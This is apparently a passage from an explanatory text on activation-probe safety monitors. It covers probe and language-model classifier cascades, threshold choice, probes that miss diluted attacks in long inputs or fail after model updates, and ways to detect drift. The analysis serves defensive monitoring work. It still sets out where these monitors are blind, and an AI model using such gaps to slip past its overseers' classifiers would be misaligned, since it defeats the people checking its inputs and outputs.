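They used the median because their probes were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest uncertainty. Selecting scores around the median did better than selecting the highest or lowest scores. Averaging the two classifiers' scores did better than taking the higher score or using only the second classifier's.

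With fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second classifier, the cascade matched that model's AUROC while using it for only 40% of messages. Adding fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved on the probe's result even though Gemma did worse than the probe on its own, so the two must have made somewhat different errors. Adding prompted Gemma-3-1B, however, lowered the result well below the probe's. No cascade beat prompted Llama-3.3-70B used on every message, though some came close with much less compute.

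The median works in this experiment because half of the test conversations are high-stakes, so it falls between the two classes. In the million-message example, almost all of the middle 10%, from the 450,000th to the 550,000th message, would be clearly harmless. The uncertain cases would be near the top of the ranking. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the median band for a deployed system, where they expect the probe to flag messages for further processing.

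Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the message as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, it treats the message as harmful.
- If the score is between them, the language model decides.

These thresholds need not be equally far from the probe's usual threshold. The invented example below, where the usual threshold is 0.5, shows how a cascade can outperform both of its parts.

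| Probe score | Actual class | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Harmless | Right | Right |
| 0.20 | Harmless | Right | Wrong |
| 0.40 | Harmful | Wrong | Right |
| 0.60 | Harmless | Wrong | Right |
| 0.80 | Harmful | Right | Right |
| 0.95 | Harmful | Right | Wrong |

The probe and the language model each make two errors. With τ₁ = 0.3 and τ₂ = 0.7, the cascade sends only the two middle messages to the language model and makes no errors.

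Kramár and colleagues find good thresholds by first sending every message to the language model. They then return messages to the probe from the two ends of the ranking, always choosing the step that adds the least error per model call saved. A step can also remove an error, as in the example when the probe takes over the message at 0.20.

Kramár and colleagues got their lowest weighted error from a cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of inputs. This error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and most overlap. They also drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the best points on the curves are probably somewhat optimistic.

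They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost, which corresponds to using Flash for about 2% of inputs if those inputs are of average length. Using it for 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using it for all inputs, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures can't describe the same setting unless the inputs sent to Flash were much shorter than average. An appendix gives the share for the lowest-error cascade as about 3%. The exact saving is therefore unclear, though it is large on any of these figures.

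Anthropic's production system uses a single threshold to decide which messages the probe passes to the text-based classifier. If the probe's score is below the threshold, that score is final. Otherwise, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, calculated before conversion to probabilities. The probe can't block a message without a second check, which suits a service where wrongful refusals are harmful. In the shadow deployment, fewer than one in 100 of the messages that the probe passed on led to a flag.

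Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two text-based classifiers agreed more closely than the scores of the probe and a text-based classifier. This probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding another text-based classifier. However, they tested this on attempts to get past the safeguards, not on ordinary traffic.

A second classifier can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. For the probe with 430 hits and 9,990 false alarms, that leaves 387 hits and about 100 false alarms, so 79% of the remaining alarms are correct. If the developer lowers the probe's threshold so that it catches 85% of harmful messages at a 20% false-positive rate, the probe and second classifier together find 765 harmful messages but raise about 2,000 false alarms, and the second classifier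 has to process about 200,000 messages.

### When the probe is confidently wrong

The second classifier in a cascade can't correct the probe's errors on messages it never receives. This is a serious weakness under distribution shift, because the probe doesn't necessarily give unfamiliar messages uncertain scores.

In long inputs to Gemini, the ordinary attention probe missed most attacks, while Flash caught most attacks. A cascade of the two would use Flash only for inputs that scored between the thresholds. If all the attacks that the probe missed scored below τ₁, the cascade would miss them too, even though Flash could have caught most of them. Widening the band would help little, because dilution gives long attacks nearly the same scores as long harmless inputs.

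Kramár and colleagues built their cascade with a probe that already handled long inputs well, so the cascade's good results don't show how well it would work under a shift that the probe's designers hadn't anticipated.

False positives are easier to manage. In the experiments by David and colleagues, probes flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in an unfamiliar tool-use format. Anthropic's design would use extra computation to check these conversations with the second classifier, but the two-threshold rule would treat any that scored above τ₂ as harmful without checking them.

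A developer can send some messages to the second classifier regardless of their probe scores. Good candidates are inputs that differ visibly from the training data, such as much longer messages or messages in a new language. The developer can add a random sample to look for problems nobody has thought of, but this finds rare misses slowly. The probe in the million-message example missed 570 harmful messages. A random 1% of the unflagged messages would contain about six of them, and a second classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would find five of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

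### When the monitored model changes

A probe can also become less accurate when the developer updates the model, even if the users stay the same. The probe's weights w were fitted to the old model's activations, and an update can change what the activations represent.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear last-token probes on the original models, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

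Quantization did very little damage. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the tests and never dropped below 0.70. It fell by at least that much in 43% of the tests with LoRA and 54% with QLoRA. After either kind of fine-tuning, AUROC was below 0.70 for about one in seven probes. Merging the LoRA weights into the model instead of keeping them separate made almost no difference.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. The table gives medians over all twelve kinds of update, including the nearly harmless ones.

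| Probe | AUROC before the update | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes messages | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely fell, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate dropped by nearly 12 points. Duan measured recall at that rate after the update, so resetting the threshold wouldn't recover the loss.

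Personal data may be a narrow feature that fine-tuning easily displaces. The choice of updates could also explain part of the damage, since two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal data from text. Rakuten's probes avoid the problem because they use a separate sidecar model, which can stay the same when the main model changes. Text-based classifiers have the same advantage.

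The information the probes use usually survived the model updates. Duan's new probes, trained on the updated models, recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also repaired old probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones.

Suppose the old model represents harmful requests as (2, 0) and harmless ones as (−2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) scores them 2 and −2. If the update changes the activations to (0, 2) and (0, −2), both scores become 0, and no threshold can separate them. A map that swaps the two coordinates of each new activation restores the original scores, and learning it requires only pairs of old and new activations.

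This realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes in a test of 216 cases. Duan's standard for a successful repair was lenient: recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC above 0.70. But personal-data probes that had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC recovered to 0.853–0.861, close to their original 0.855.

A developer who trained a probe on synthetic data may not need realignment after a model update, because the labelled texts are still valid. Running them through the new model and fitting a new probe takes little compute, as does rerunning the old test set to check whether the existing probe has become less accurate. Realignment is more useful when the developer had to delete real training messages for privacy reasons.

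Duan used two fairly small models and public or templated data. All the probes read the last token of the prompt, so the results may not apply to probes that pool activations across a message. In a small additional test, probes that read the model's replies lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Probes on replies may therefore need to be checked even more often.

Another approach is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. If an update rotates all the activations together, these similarities stay the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes of this kind with a version of Duan's method. The updates it tests use only 256 or 512 training examples, so it doesn't show how well such probes would work after a larger change.

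### Noticing drift without labels

Old test sets can reveal damage from a model update, but a developer has to watch live traffic to detect a change in what users write. The simplest signal is the flag rate. A probe that normally flags 1% of messages should flag about 1,000 in every 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 31 if messages are independent. A count of 1,300 is very unlikely to be chance, but the cause could be more attacks, a new kind of harmless message or a software fault.

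The distribution of scores is more informative than the flag rate alone. McKenzie and colleagues suggest tracking the most recent scores to estimate the cascade's median, and the same record can show whether the median or the top 1% has moved. Separate records for each language, product and message-length range would show a shift that an overall average hides.

Duan also cites two general methods for predicting accuracy on unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, 2022) use labelled data to set a confidence cut-off. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of that data, they choose the cut-off so that 5% of its predictions have confidence below it. If 12% of its predictions on new data fall below the cut-off, the estimated error rate is 12%.

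*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) instead compares how often pairs of neural networks agree on old and new data. In many of its tests, agreement fell in step with accuracy, so a developer could estimate the loss of accuracy without labelling the new data.

Both methods estimate accuracy, which is a poor measure of a probe when harmful messages are rare. A probe that flagged nothing in the million-message example would be 99.9% accurate. The confidence method also fails when a probe is confidently wrong, as a cascade does. The agreement method fails when the classifiers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were all trained on the same synthetic data.

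Comparing the probe with a prompted language model on a random sample reduces that risk, because the prompted model didn't learn from the synthetic examples. If the two start to disagree more often, the developer can read the messages they disagree on first. To check recall directly, the developer can keep a set of labelled harmful messages and regularly add new ones in the languages, lengths and formats that users have started to use.
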